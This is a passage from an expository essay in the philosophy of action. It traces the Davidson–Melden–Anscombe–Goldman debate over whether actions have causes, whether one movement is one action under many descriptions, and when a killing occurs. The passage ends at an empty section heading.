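# Action descriptions and causation: whether actions have causes when one bodily movement can be many actions

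## The question: an arm goes up, and someone raises it

The philosophy of action studies what people do, as distinct from what merely happens to them or inside them, and how to explain it. When a person moves a limb, processes in the nerves and muscles make the limb move. Philosophers on both sides of a long-running dispute accept this, but they disagree over whether the person's action also has causes, and whether the person's reasons for acting can be among them.

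The stock example is a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. A. I. Melden used it in his book *Free Action* (1961), and Donald Davidson, who became his best-known critic, took it over from him. Nerves fire, muscles in the man's shoulder contract, and his arm goes up. He raises his arm, and he signals to the traffic behind. He does so because he wants to turn safely and thinks a signal will help. A physiologist could confirm that the nerves fired, the muscles contracted and the arm went up without knowing anything about roads or what the man had in mind. But raising an arm and signalling make sense only of somebody who is doing something. Yet a bystander would see a single movement, the arm going up, and not a rising followed by a raising and then a signalling.

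### Events, descriptions and reasons

An event is something that happens at a time and place, like the contraction of the muscles or the arm's going up. A particular event, such as this man's raising of his arm at noon, happens only once, while a kind of event, such as arm-raising, happens every time anybody raises an arm. The phrase "raising his arm" can stand for either. Joe Friggieri, in *Actions and Bodily Movements*, attributes much of the perplexity over Davidson's claim that actions are bodily movements to a failure to distinguish particular actions from kinds of action. As a claim about kinds it would be false, since an arm also goes up when a doctor lifts it. The claim worth arguing about is that this man's raising of his arm at noon was the same particular event as his arm's going up.

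An action is something a person (the agent) does, and a bodily movement is an event, such as an arm's going up. The verb "move" blurs the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, the ordinary-language philosopher J. L. Austin held that "the agent moved his leg" is ambiguous, because it can mean roughly that the agent caused his leg to move or, more specifically, that he performed a movement with it. Where the difference matters, it helps to use "moving the body" for what the agent does and "motion" for what the body undergoes.

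Any event fits many descriptions. Suppose the driver's sleeve brushes a child asleep beside him, so that by raising his arm he also wakes the child. He meant to signal and did not know he was waking anyone. Elizabeth Anscombe, the British philosopher whose *Intention* (1957) brought the phrase "under a description" into use, would say that the driver did one thing, which was intentional under the description "signalling" and unintentional under "waking the child". Davidson later took the same view. To consider an action under a description is to consider it as fitting one of its true descriptions.

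A cause makes an event happen, as the contraction of the muscles made the arm go up. A reason is what the driver saw in favour of acting. In *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), which reprints his papers from 1963 onwards, Davidson says a reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain sort and a belief that the action in hand is of that sort. The attitude can be anything from a lifelong principle to a passing whim. The driver wants to warn the cars behind him and believes that raising his arm will do it. Citing this attitude and belief gives a reason explanation, while citing the nerves and muscles gives a physiological explanation, at least of the motion.

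Causation is a relation between two events, while an explanation is a statement that makes an event intelligible, and its success depends partly on its wording. "He raised his arm because he wanted to signal" is a good explanation, but "He woke the child because he wanted to signal" is a bad one, even if the raising and the waking were a single event. A listener would infer from the second that the man thought waking the child was a way of signalling. Davidson builds this dependence on wording into his definition of a reason, on which a person's reason for an action is always a reason for it under some particular description.

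### What is left over

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose later work set the terms of the dispute, notes that when I raise my arm, my arm goes up. He then asks what is "left over" if we subtract the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it. It seems that something must be left over. *Arm Raising and Arm Rising* (1980) opens with the reason: my arm's having risen is necessary for my having raised it, but not sufficient, so it is natural to look for a further condition that would make up the difference.

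The obvious candidates for the remainder are inner accompaniments of the motion, such as a feeling, a wish or an effort of will. Wittgenstein raises problems for each. He considers whether the remainder might be kinaesthetic sensations, the feelings of position and movement in muscles and joints. But he also imagines a person in a laboratory who, with his eyes shut and under an electric current, says he is moving his arm up and down while the arm stays still. If a doctor lifted the arm at that moment, the person would have the feeling and his arm would rise, but he would not have raised it. The remainder is not a wish either, because someone who raises his arm in the ordinary way does not wish for it to go up and then see the wish come true. Nor does he usually try to raise it. Wittgenstein also remarks that willing, if it is to be more than a kind of wishing, must be the action itself, so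 it cannot be what remains when the arm's rising is subtracted from the action.

Wittgenstein instead describes how people relate to their own voluntary movements. I do not have to wait for my arm to go up, as I might wait for my heart to stop thudding, and I do not say "See, my arm is going up!" when I raise it. Voluntary movement, he suggests, is marked by the absence of surprise. These observations seem right, but he describes the difference without explaining what it consists in, so a reader who wanted to know what is left after the subtraction will be unsatisfied.

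Wittgenstein subtracts one fact from another, but two facts may concern a single event. That a man was injured and that he was burned are different facts, and the second tells us more, though there need only have been one event. Davidson uses this example to show that we often redescribe an event in terms of its cause. When we call the injury a burn, we also say what produced it. So what is left over in the driver's case could be a fact about where the motion came from, with no second event. This is the answer given by causalists, who hold that a reason explains an action by being, or involving, a cause of it. As Maria Alvarez summarizes it in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements* (2013), Davidson's early theory holds that an intentional action is, roughly, a movement of the agent's body caused by a reason, in the form of a mental event or state.

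### The dispute since the 1950s

Few of the philosophers who wrote on action in the 1950s would have accepted that answer. Many of them thought that reasons could not cause anything. According to the abstract of *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, they held that someone who says "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" is not citing the decision as a cause of the kneeling. The main influences were Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle, whose *The Concept of Mind* (1949) attacked the picture of the mind as hidden machinery behind behaviour. Constantine Sandis (2015), in *One Fell Swoop*, traces how the view spread through *Studies in Philosophical Psychology*, a series of short monographs that Davidson later nicknamed the "small red books". Melden's *Free Action* was the seventh. A reviewer of that volume wrote in 1963 that the series was a major philosophical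 revolution, which would rid talk of human affairs of pseudo-mechanistic concepts. These philosophers relied mainly on two arguments. One was that causal claims rest on laws and on induction from repeated cases, whereas people can usually say why they are acting without either. The other, the logical connection argument, was that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas a reason and the action it explains are conceptually linked. Sandis cautions that the books disagreed with one another more sharply than Davidson allowed when he dismissed them together.

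Davidson's paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" broke the consensus in 1963. Its most influential argument concerns the word "because". A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. The driver might want both to signal and to wave to a friend on the pavement. Either wish would make sense of his raising his arm, so if he raised it because of only one of them, something else must distinguish that one. Davidson proposed that it caused the action. This view, causalism, has been the majority view ever since, and the same history notes that philosophers now often treat it as an obvious truth. Giuseppina D'Oro, who dissents, argues in *Reasons and causes* that causalism owes more to a change in philosophers' assumptions about philosophy itself than to its victories in argument. In *On an imaginary dialogue between a causalist and an anti-causalist* (2019),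 she responds to the argument from "because". She holds that someone who asks which reason was the real one wants to know which makes most sense of the action, given what we know of the person, and she admits that in some cases this will not settle the matter. The causalist replies that there is a fact about why the person acted even when nobody can find it out. That reply has force, because the driver surely either was or was not waving to his friend, even if the evidence doesn't show which.

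### Four claims

Near the end of the 1963 paper Davidson brings a charge against Melden in particular. Melden holds that in many cases an action and a movement of the body are one and the same. He accepts that something causes the movement, yet he will not allow that whatever does so also causes the action. "This is, I think, a contradiction," Davidson writes. He does not spell out the steps, and they need a premise that he leaves unstated. Set out in full, and with Melden's denial in its strongest form, the conflict is between four claims:

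1. Some actions are identical with bodily movements.
2. Those bodily movements have causes.
3. Whatever causes an event causes anything identical with it.
4. Actions have no causes.

Suppose the driver's raising of his arm is one of the actions in claim 1, so that it is the same event as his arm's going up. By claim 2, something caused the arm to go up, say the contraction of his muscles. By claim 3, the contraction also caused the raising. By claim 4, nothing caused the raising. Each claim has some appeal on its own, but anyone who accepts three of them has to reject the other.

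Claim 1 is only about some actions, so the puzzle does not depend on a sweeping theory. Friggieri lists things people do that involve no movement, such as working out a long sum in one's head or lying perfectly still in bed. These cases do not remove the contradiction, which needs only one action that is identical with a movement. Weakening claim 4 does not remove it either. In Davidson's report, Melden denies only that the movement's causes are the action's causes, which would allow the action to have other causes. But claims 1 to 3 entail that the movement's causes are the action's causes, so they contradict this weaker denial too. Davidson adds that Melden's reasons, if good, would show that actions cannot have causes at all.

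Davidson gives up claim 4. On his account, the driver already wanted to arrive safely, and noticing his turn coming up caused him to raise his arm. But one can reject claim 4 without being a causalist, by holding that the driver's action has causes, such as events in his nerves, and denying that his reason is one of them. Anscombe's position is close to this. She does not deny that actions have causes, but she holds that someone who asks "Why?" to learn a person's reason is not asking for a cause.

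Jennifer Hornsby, a British philosopher of action, rejects claim 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that the movements of an agent's body are never actions. The action is the agent's moving of the arm, and the arm's motion is an effect of it, much as the light's coming on is an effect of flipping a switch. Alvarez and John Hyman, in *Agents and their Actions* (1998), more radically question whether actions are events at all. If they are not, no action can be identical with an event such as an arm's going up. Either view removes the contradiction, but Melden, as Davidson reports him, can accept neither, because he asserts that some actions are identical with movements.

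Neither Melden nor Davidson disputes claim 2. Both think the driver's arm goes up because of what happens in his body, though someone else might hold that a free movement begins without a cause.

That leaves claim 3, which Melden has to reject to be consistent. The claim treats "causes" as what logicians call extensional, meaning that a sentence about what caused an event stays true when one description of the event replaces another. If the contraction caused the arm to go up, and the arm's going up was the event that woke the child, then the contraction caused the event that woke the child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Davidson's considered view is that causal relations hold between events however we describe them, and that only laws and explanations depend on the description. A defender of Melden would have to say that "cause" works more like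 "explain", so that redescribing an event can make a true statement about its cause false. The defender would then have to accept that the muscles caused the event at noon when we call it the arm's going up, but did not cause that same event when we call it the driver's raising his arm.

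## One action under several descriptions

Davidson and a defender of Melden can disagree about what caused the event at noon only if they are talking about the same event. Anscombe's main example of one action with many descriptions is a man poisoning a household by pumping contaminated water into its supply.

### The man at the pump

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe imagines a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a cumulative poison. In the version told in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, nobody will notice its effects until it is too late for a cure. The man knows about the poison and wants the household dead. He moves his arm up and down, operates the pump, replenishes the water supply, and poisons the household. Has he performed four actions or one?

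Anscombe answers that the man performs one action. Because his fingers are round the handle, moving his arm up and down is operating the pump. Because the pump feeds the cistern, operating it is replenishing the supply, and because the water is deadly and the household drinks it, replenishing the supply is poisoning them. Each description takes in more of the surroundings than the one before, but he does nothing more than move his arm to make it true.

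If someone asks the man why he is moving his arm, he can answer that he is working the pump. Asked why he is doing that, he can say that it is to fill the cistern, and asked why again, that it is to poison the household. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* points out that an answer to "Why?" is often a further description of the same action, so a series of such questions reveals an order among the descriptions. Anscombe calls this the A–D order, with a letter for each of the four descriptions. Each later description gives an intention with which the man does what any earlier one describes. For example, he moves his arm in order to poison the household, but he does not poison the household in order to move his arm. We can therefore count four intentions, one for each description under which the action is intentional, or a single intention, the poisoning, for which he does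 the rest.

Many other true descriptions of what he is doing never come up in his answers. For example, he is contracting certain muscles and making the pump click. If asked why he is making it click, he will say he hadn't noticed, unless he has some odd further purpose.

Anscombe then changes the story. The man still knows about the poison, but when someone challenges him he says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. She defines intentional action by a different kind of answer, so "poisoning the household" seems to drop out of the order, although his arm moves as before and the same people die. She asks whether a man can settle his intentions just by announcing them. Even if his announcement is honest, it need not clear him of blame. According to the Notre Dame page, responsibility depends on whether people knew, or should have known, that a description was true of what they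 were doing, and the hired man did know.

A person's knowledge of his own action also depends on the description. In Anscombe's example, a man knows that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank is oak or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action, so he isn't missing a separate part of what he is doing, as he would be if he didn't notice the saw squeaking. He could watch the saw the whole time and still not know whose plank it was. So we cannot infer that he knows he is sawing Smith's plank from the fact that he knows he is sawing a plank.

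Davidson took up the idea in 1963 with an example in which he comes home, flips the switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He says he has done one thing and given four descriptions of it. His reason explains what he did under only some of those descriptions, as with the driver who wakes the child.

In "Agency" (1971), Davidson uses this idea to say which events are actions. He holds that a person is the agent of an event if there is some description of what he did under which he did it intentionally. Suppose an officer fires a torpedo at a ship he takes to be the *Tirpitz* and sinks the *Bismarck*. Sinking the *Bismarck* is his action, although he didn't mean to do it, because it is the same event as his intentional sinking of the ship in front of him. Similarly, if a man deliberately tips out his cup, thinking it holds tea, and spills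 coffee, spilling the coffee is his action. But if someone else jiggles his hand and the coffee spills, the spilling is not his action, because it is not identical with anything he did intentionally.

### The identity thesis

The claim that the man at the pump performs one action acquired a name after the American philosopher Alvin Goldman attacked it in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). As Wiseman explains in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention*, it became known as the identity thesis, or the Davidson–Anscombe thesis, and it comes to this:

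If someone does X by doing Y, that person's doing X and that person's doing Y are one and the same act.

If the man poisons the household by replenishing its water, his act of poisoning is his act of replenishing. This thesis is about particular acts, so it does not imply that pumping in general is poisoning. It is also narrower than what Anscombe and Davidson believe. Someone who saws Smith's plank also saws a plank, but he does not do the first by doing the second, so the thesis does not cover this case. Anscombe and Davidson would still say that there was one sawing.

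Davidson argues for the thesis against philosophers who thought that one of the acts causes the other. Joel Feinberg had compared the way we describe actions to an accordion, because we can squeeze a description down to a finger movement or stretch it to include effects such as a startled friend or a death. He also held that to open a door we must first do something else that causes it to open, whereas we can move a finger without doing anything else first. Arthur Danto similarly distinguished basic acts from the acts they cause. Fink (2011), in *Are all Actions Movements of the Agent's Body?*, shows the problem with this view. My moving my arm is enough to cause the door's opening. If it also caused a second act, my opening the door, and that act also caused the door's opening, then the door's opening would have one more cause than it needs.

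Davidson makes the same point with a queen who moves her hand so as to pour poison into the king's ear. Suppose that by moving her hand she caused herself to kill him. She did this causing only by moving her hand, and that movement was already enough to cause his death. Her own work is then done, and "it only remains for the poison to do its." Davidson thinks Feinberg's mistake was to suppose that an event must include any effect mentioned in its description. The action, which Feinberg compares to an accordion, stays the same size while its descriptions get longer.

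This argument refutes the idea that the movement causes the killing. It is less effective against the view that the killing is distinct from the movement but related to it in some other way. Davidson then claims that doing something that causes a death is identical with causing a death, but an opponent who already doubted that the movement and the killing are the same action would doubt this too.

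Anscombe did not think that the matter called for this much argument. She says that the man who cut off Charles I's head did not have to do something further to kill him and something else to execute him, and that nobody denies this. She describes the point as "something that isn't a philosophical thesis at all", and Wiseman accepts this. On Wiseman's reading, Anscombe wrote *Intention* in response to moral disputes of the late 1950s, among them her opposition to Oxford's honorary degree for Harry Truman. She wanted to recover the ordinary question "What is she doing?", not to sketch a theory for later philosophers to finish. This reading fits what Anscombe says, but it does not answer Goldman, who did deny that there was one act and gave reasons.

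### What the phrase does not name

In "Under a Description", a 1979 paper reprinted in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind* (Anscombe 1981), Anscombe replies to two decades of misunderstanding. The most common mistake was to treat "his action under the description 'pumping'" as the name of something, and then ask how that thing is related to his action under the description "poisoning". Anscombe answers that in "Under the description 'putting the book down on the table' my action was intentional", the subject is "my action", and the rest is part of the predicate. "Under the description" works like "as" or the Latin *qua*. Someone may receive one salary from a hospital as a surgeon and another from a university as a lecturer, but we do not infer that the hospital and the university employ different people.

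For the same reason, it makes no sense to speak of doing something under a description, as some of her readers did. An event happens under every description that is true of it. But people can know, want, intend or explain something under one description and not another, so the phrase "under a description" belongs with those verbs.

Other critics asked what the action is that has all these descriptions. Arthur Cody's "Can a Single Action Have Many Different Descriptions?" had raised the general doubt in 1967, and an exchange with R. E. Dowling followed in the same journal that year. Anscombe recalls that she used to stare dumbly at the critics' question. She came to think that it rests on a picture of a bare thing standing behind all that is true of it, like a man who is neither tall nor short nor anything else until we add his qualities. The right reply is to give any one of the descriptions.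 For example, the action that was a signalling and a waking of the child was the driver's raising of his arm.

The phrase also does not imply that agents think about descriptions. A bird lands on a twig to peck at some seed, and the twig is smeared with bird-lime, a sticky trap. The bird meant to land on the twig but not on bird-lime, and it made only one landing. We can call that landing intentional under the description "landing on the twig" and unintentional under the description "landing on bird-lime" without supposing that the bird has any words.

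Anscombe thinks that someone who says all this doesn't need a theory of when events are identical. Dickens wrote both *David Copperfield* and *Bleak House*, so the same person wrote both, and any theory of personal identity that denied it could be rejected at once. She holds that a theory of events must likewise respect the fact that putting the book down on the table and putting it down in a puddle of ink were, on that occasion, the same action. Davidson tried to give a criterion. He doubted that sameness of time and place was enough, because a metal ball can grow warmer while it turns through 35 degrees, and the warming and the turning seem to be two events. In 1969 he proposed instead that x and y are one event just when they have exactly the same causes and effects. He later withdrew this after the American philosopher W. V. Quine objected that it was circular, because causes and effects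 are themselves events, and we would need to know which events are identical before we could apply the test. In retrospect, Anscombe's refusal to offer a criterion looks wiser, though it means she can offer only examples and comparisons to a critic who wants a rule.

### Intentional and unintentional at once

Leibniz's law is the principle that if x and y are the same thing, whatever is true of x is true of y. It seems to conflict with Davidson's view that flipping the light switch and alerting the burglar are the same action. The blog post *Actions* (2011) sets out this objection, which the blogger had earlier found convincing. According to the objection, flipping the switch was intentional and alerting the burglar was not, so they are not the same action.

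The reasoning is valid, and anyone who accepts Leibniz's law cannot avoid its conclusion by insisting that the actions are identical, but it misdescribes the property. After reading "Under a Description", the blogger concluded that being intentional, without qualification, is not a property that one action has and the other lacks. There is a single action, which is intentional under the description "flipping the switch" but not under the description "alerting the burglar". Those are different properties, and one thing can have the first while lacking the second. Anscombe compares this to Socrates, who is one man even though he is taller than Theaetetus and not taller than Plato.

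Davidson reaches the same result by a different route in "Adverbs of Action" (1985). He denies that "intentionally" stands for a property of events. As with "possibly" or "allegedly", replacing one name or description of a thing with another after the word can make a true sentence false. Oedipus intentionally married Jocasta, and Jocasta was his mother, but he did not intentionally marry his mother. Saying that someone did something intentionally tells us how he viewed it. Davidson admits a drawback. We can infer "He did it" from "He did it slowly" by the form of the sentence, since we are only dropping something said about the event. On his account, the inference from "He did it intentionally" to "He did it" depends on what "intentionally" means and not on the sentence's form.

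Whether an action is intentional depends on how it is described, even where nobody wants to multiply actions. Oedipus struck an old man on the road, and the old man was his father. He struck the old man intentionally and his father unintentionally, though he struck one blow. Kim usually counts more events than Davidson does, but he would have to agree that there was one striking here, because the same two people stand in the same relation. A critic may suspect that the idea of an action's being intentional under a description is a trick for defending any identity by moving the differences into the descriptions. But the Oedipus case shows that people who divide actions finely need the idea as much as Anscombe does, so the argument from Leibniz's law gives no reason to prefer their view.

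Properties that have nothing to do with the agent's point of view are a harder test. The linguist and philosopher Terence Parsons objected that if one event is both a turning on and an alerting, and is of both the light and the burglar, we should be able to conclude that Davidson turned on the burglar and alerted the light. Davidson replies that only the turning on is directly his. "I alerted the burglar" means that he did something that caused the burglar to be alert, and what he did was turn on the light. He deals in the same way with a catapult that he arms slowly by turning a crank rapidly. His act is rapid, and its effect, the bending of the wooden arm, is slow. But he cannot do this with someone who swims the English Channel in record time, because the swim is fast for a swim and slow for a crossing, and there is no second event to be the slow one. Davidson admits that he has no really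 satisfactory treatment of this. He points out that "tall" raises the same problem, since a man may be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player, and nobody concludes that he is two men. That seems a fair defence, because "slow" also needs a standard of comparison, so one swim can be both fast and slow.

### An act for every property

Goldman holds that an act is a person's exemplifying (having or displaying) a certain property at a certain time, so different properties give different acts. According to Anscombe's report of Goldman's view, a man who says "Hello" loudly performs two acts, saying "Hello" and saying it loudly. The man at the pump performs at least four, though Goldman does not think he exerts himself four times. The acts form a structure in which he poisons the household by replenishing the supply, replenishes it by operating the pump, and operates the pump by moving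 his arm.

Jaegwon Kim had already proposed something similar for events in general. As Davidson reports it, two sentences describe the same event only if they truly ascribe the same properties or relations to the same particular things. Stabbing and killing are different relations, since many stabbings kill nobody. So on this view, Brutus stabbing Caesar and Brutus killing Caesar were two events. Kim accepted this and added that explaining why Brutus killed Caesar is not the same as explaining why he stabbed him.

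If Kim is right, the contradiction Davidson finds in Melden does not arise. On his view, the driver's raising his arm consists in a man's standing in a certain relation to his arm, and the arm's going up consists in the arm's changing position. These involve different things and different properties, so the identity Melden asserts would be false.

Davidson thinks that Kim's remark about explanation proves nothing, because explaining why Walter Scott died is not necessarily explaining why the author of *Waverley* died, though even Kim allows that there was only one death. Nor does it matter that the stabbing might not have been fatal, since it was in fact a killing. Davidson also argues that Brutus's plan would have been futile if, after stabbing Caesar, he still had to perform a separate action of killing him. This last argument is weaker than it looks. A man who signs a mortgage becomes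 a homeowner and a debtor at once, and these are two changes in his position although he has nothing left to do about the second. Goldman can likewise say that Brutus performed several acts through one exertion.

Goldman's main argument concerns the word "by". The player checkmated his opponent by moving his queen, but he did not move his queen by checkmating his opponent or by moving his queen. The relation holds in only one direction, and no act bears it to itself. If the checkmating and the moving were one act, that act would have to bear the relation to itself, so Goldman concludes that they are two acts.

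Anscombe replies that the President of the United States is Commander-in-Chief by being President, and is not President by being Commander-in-Chief. By Goldman's reasoning, the President and the Commander-in-Chief would be two people. A one-way "by" can therefore connect two things that are true of a single individual. Goldman might answer that "by" connects two conditions, being President and being Commander-in-Chief, and that acts as he conceives them are like these conditions, not like the person who is in both. But then his argument only works for someone who already conceives of acts in his way. Davidson can also explain why "by" runs one way. "The queen killed the king by pouring poison in his ear" amounts to "The queen poured poison in his ear, thus causing his death". The two descriptions can't be swapped, because the pouring caused the death and not the reverse.

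Davidson also has a positive argument, based on how adverbs work. "Sebastian strolled through the streets of Bologna at 2 a.m." entails that Sebastian strolled through the streets of Bologna. Davidson explains this by taking the sentence to mean that there was an event which was a stroll by Sebastian, was in the streets of Bologna, and was going on at 2 a.m. Without the hour, the description is still true of the same stroll. If we treat Goldman's greeting the same way, there was one saying of "Hello", and it was loud. Goldman can also explain why saying "Hello" loudly entails saying "Hello", since nobody can have the first property without the second, but his explanation requires two acts rather than one.

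The way we ordinarily count also favours Davidson and Anscombe. Anscombe asks how many battles were fought at Waterloo in 1815, and how many landings the bird made. These questions have plain answers, and Goldman would need to say that the bird made one landing but performed several acts of landing. She grants that "How many actions did you do this morning?" has no answer, but neither does "How many things are in this room?", and we can still count the chairs. She tests any argument about the identity of actions by constructing a parallel argument about people or objects and seeing whether anyone would accept it. Goldman opens his book with John, who moves his hand, frightens away a fly, moves his queen and does three other things, and asks whether John has performed six acts. Anscombe says that she can have no view until she hears more, because John might be playing several games at once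 and scaring off the fly by blowing a raspberry.

None of this proves that there are no acts in Goldman's sense. Someone may use "act" to mean a person's having a property at a time, and will then count as many acts as properties. But Goldman cannot use these acts to show that Anscombe miscounted, because she was not counting them.

### When a killing happens

Anscombe noticed that her own example raises an awkward question about when the man at the pump poisons the household. Davidson sharpened the puzzle in 1969. He imagined pouring poison into the water tank of a spaceship on earth, intending to kill the traveller, who takes a drink on reaching Mars and dies. According to the identity thesis, the killing is the pouring. The pouring ended before the ship took off, and so did the killing, which means that Davidson has killed a man who is still alive and on his way to Mars.

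At first Davidson accepted this conclusion and tried to make it easier to accept. Calling the pouring a killing describes it by an effect, and people seldom describe an event by an effect that has not happened yet. As the death becomes more certain, "You have killed him" sounds less strange. He also thought that we confuse two sorts of description. A stone has not finished rolling to the bottom of a hill until it gets there. But a host has finished inviting Smith to a party once he mails the card, although mailing it counts as inviting Smith only if the card arrives.

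In "Adverbs of Action" Davidson changed his mind about part of this. Arthur puts a time bomb in a suitcase and the suitcase on an aeroplane, which the bomb later destroys. Davidson still holds that Arthur's placing of the bomb and his destroying of the aeroplane were one action and took place at the same time. But we cannot say "Arthur has destroyed the aeroplane" before the bomb goes off, just as we cannot call a man a grandfather before his grandchild is born. A man can become a grandfather after his own death, without any change in himself, and Arthur's action can likewise become the destroying of an aeroplane long after he has finished acting.

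Davidson gave up the assumption that "When did Arthur destroy the aeroplane?" has a single answer. The sentence "Arthur destroyed the aeroplane" does not name an action. He analyses it as the claim that there were two events, that Arthur was the agent of the first, that the second was a destruction of the aeroplane, and that the first caused the second. The two events may be hours apart, so a full answer to the original question gives both times. "When did Arthur's action of destroying the aeroplane occur?" is a different question, and its answer is the time at which he placed the bomb. Similarly, in the spaceship example, Davidson's action took place on earth, but it would be misleading to say without qualification that he killed the traveller before take-off.

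The analysis applies to places as well as times. Davidson recalls the case of Thomas, who fought with a man named Humphries on an Irish ship about fifteen miles off the Welsh coast. Humphries went overboard and was lost. Thomas appealed against his conviction for manslaughter, arguing that an Irish court had no jurisdiction because the death had not happened on board. Davidson thinks the court was right to reject the appeal, since Thomas acted on the ship and only the death happened in the sea. The same puzzle arises without an agent. When the sun melts the snow, the sun's activity and the melting may also differ in time and place.

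The revised view still has the odd consequence that "He killed him" and "his killing of him" can have different dates, when in ordinary speech they seem to go together and we would expect them to share one. But the alternatives are odder. If the killing lasts from the pouring until the victim's death, a poisoner who dies while the ship is in flight is still killing after his own death. If it happens at the moment of the victim's death, the poisoner does not begin killing until he is dead. Anyone who distinguishes the killing from the pouring, as Goldman does, also has to choose a date for the killing, so counting two acts does not help here.

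Anscombe grants that one of Goldman's arguments is not frivolous. John pulls a trigger, the gun goes off, and the bullet kills Jim. Pulling the trigger caused the gun to go off. If pulling the trigger was the killing, then John's killing of Jim caused the gun to go off, which sounds wrong. But it may be either false or only a strange thing to say. A defender of Melden must settle the same question about the driver's muscles and the raising of his arm.

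## Melden's argument that actions have no causes

"The driver's muscles caused him to raise his arm" sounds wrong in much the same way as "John's killing of Jim caused the gun to go off". Melden argued in "Action" (1956), and at greater length in *Free Action* (1961), that the first sentence is false. He granted that a person's muscles make his arm go up, and he thought that philosophers who try to set limits on what science can explain have a poor record. He denied only that anyone who found out what made the arm go up would have found a cause of the driver's action.

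His main target is a formula that he puts as "action equals bodily movement plus motive". On this formula, raising an arm is the arm's rising together with a mental occurrence, the motive, that makes it rise. Melden does not number his steps, but he has three arguments against theories of this sort:

1. Movements that are exactly alike can be a signal, a stretch or no action at all, depending on the circumstances and on any rules in force.
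2. Adding a further event to a movement, whether in the body or in the mind, never turns the movement into an action.
3. If something caused a person's conduct, the person would be its helpless victim.

Melden tries to show with his first two arguments that causes have nothing to do with whether a movement is an action, and with his third that causes would leave no room for action.

### Signals, stretches and spasms

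Suppose that on Monday the driver comes to a turning and raises his arm. Because of the rules of the road and the traffic behind him, he is signalling. On Tuesday he raises his arm in the same way on an empty road, and when his passenger asks why, he answers "To stretch my muscles." Melden allows that he might equally well answer "No reason at all". On Wednesday a spasm throws his arm up, and he performs no action. In another of Melden's examples, putting coloured pieces of paper in a grocer's palm counts as paying him only because of an elaborate system of conventions and statutes, though anyone in the shop can see the payment take place. In a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example that doesn't involve the law, a woman moves her head, and she may be agreeing with someone or shaking an insect off her ear.

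Readers disagree about how much Melden's theory depends on rules. According to Davis (1975), Myles Brand took Melden to hold that a movement is an action only if the person is obeying an appropriate rule, while Jerome Shaffer called the theory "contextual". Davis thinks the theory is more flexible than Brand allows, and *Free Action* supports Davis's reading. No rule governs stretching, and Melden says that someone could have the concept of an action without the concept of a traffic rule. Melden claims that nobody understands what an action is without seeing that people act for reasons among other people, so that descriptions like "paying" and "signalling" can be true of what they do.

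The circumstances are a better guide to which action the driver performed than to whether he performed one. Suppose Wednesday's spasm had happened at Monday's turning, with the same traffic behind. The other drivers would have taken it for a signal, and Melden himself writes that people will understand this movement as signalling in the right circumstances, whatever the person intends. Yet the driver would have done nothing. Something besides the road and its rules distinguishes the spasm from the signal, and the obvious candidate is what made the arm go up. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science has a similar pair of cases. Someone who jumps back from a car and bumps into the person behind him has done something, but someone who bumps into that person in a dizzy spell has not, even if his body moves in exactly the same way.

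Davidson raises a related difficulty about a man who does raise his arm. The man is approaching a turn and knows that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is the way to do it. If he then raises his arm, perhaps he signals, as Melden suggests. But he may have forgotten the turn and be stretching. The conditions show that he had a reason to raise his arm, but not that he raised it for that reason. On Melden's account, his signalling might not even be intentional.

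Melden would probably answer that this is the wrong place to look for an explanation. In *Free Action*, he says that when we ask for a man's motive, we have already settled that he acted, and we want to learn more about him and what he was doing. This describes ordinary curiosity about people well, but we still need an account of what we settled when we decided that Monday's movement was an action and Wednesday's was not.

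### One event, or two events alike

"The same movement" can mean one particular event, such as the driver's raising of his arm on Monday, or similar events on different occasions, as when people say that the driver made the same movement on Tuesday as on Monday. The British philosopher and psychologist U. T. Place distinguishes these two senses in *Mentalism and the Explanation of Behaviour* (1973). He points out that even a well-trained rat's successive presses on a lever differ at least in when they occur, and that when we call them the same we mean that they are alike in some respect. Very different things can be alike in some respect. Place remarks that cigarettes and the lack of rain in the southern Sahara do the same thing, in that both kill large numbers of people.

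Melden's argument from circumstances concerns similar events. Monday's movement can differ from Tuesday's in being a signal, but not from itself. If we say that Monday's movement might not have been a signal had the country's rules been different, we are still comparing what happened with something similar that might have happened. The argument from addition also depends on such a comparison, because Melden asks whether anything is present whenever an arm's rising is an action and absent whenever it is not.

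The helpless-victim argument, the claim that an action is identical with a movement, and Melden's conclusion all concern particular events. The helpless-victim argument is about what led to one event, since a person cannot be the victim of a resemblance between events. The identity claim is about an action and the movement made on the same occasion, so a signal on Monday could not be identical with a stretch on Tuesday. Melden concludes that whatever caused the driver's arm to go up on Monday did not cause the driver's raising of it on Monday.

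The comparison of similar events supports a weaker conclusion than Melden wants. Suppose the same sort of muscle contraction came before Monday's signal and Tuesday's stretch. It follows that a contraction of that sort isn't what makes a movement a signal, which seems true and worth saying. But Melden needs a further step, from "the causes of this movement do not make it a signal" to "this signal does not have those causes".

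Place discusses a similar inference that starts from the reverse case, in which different movements count as the same action. Many philosophers, he says, had noticed that a person can do the same thing on two occasions by quite different movements, provided that the result is the same. They argued that whatever explains the movements cannot explain what the two doings have in common, and so actions need a different sort of explanation. Place replies that experimental psychologists routinely explain behaviour of this kind causally. In the tradition of B. F. Skinner, a rat counts as pressing the lever whenever it gets the lever down, with any amount of force and any part of its body, and experimenters look for regular connections between the rat's conditions and its presses. A rat's lever-pressing is very different from a driver's signal, but the philosophers had hoped to rule out causal explanation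 for anything that we classify by its result, which includes lever-presses.

### Two burns

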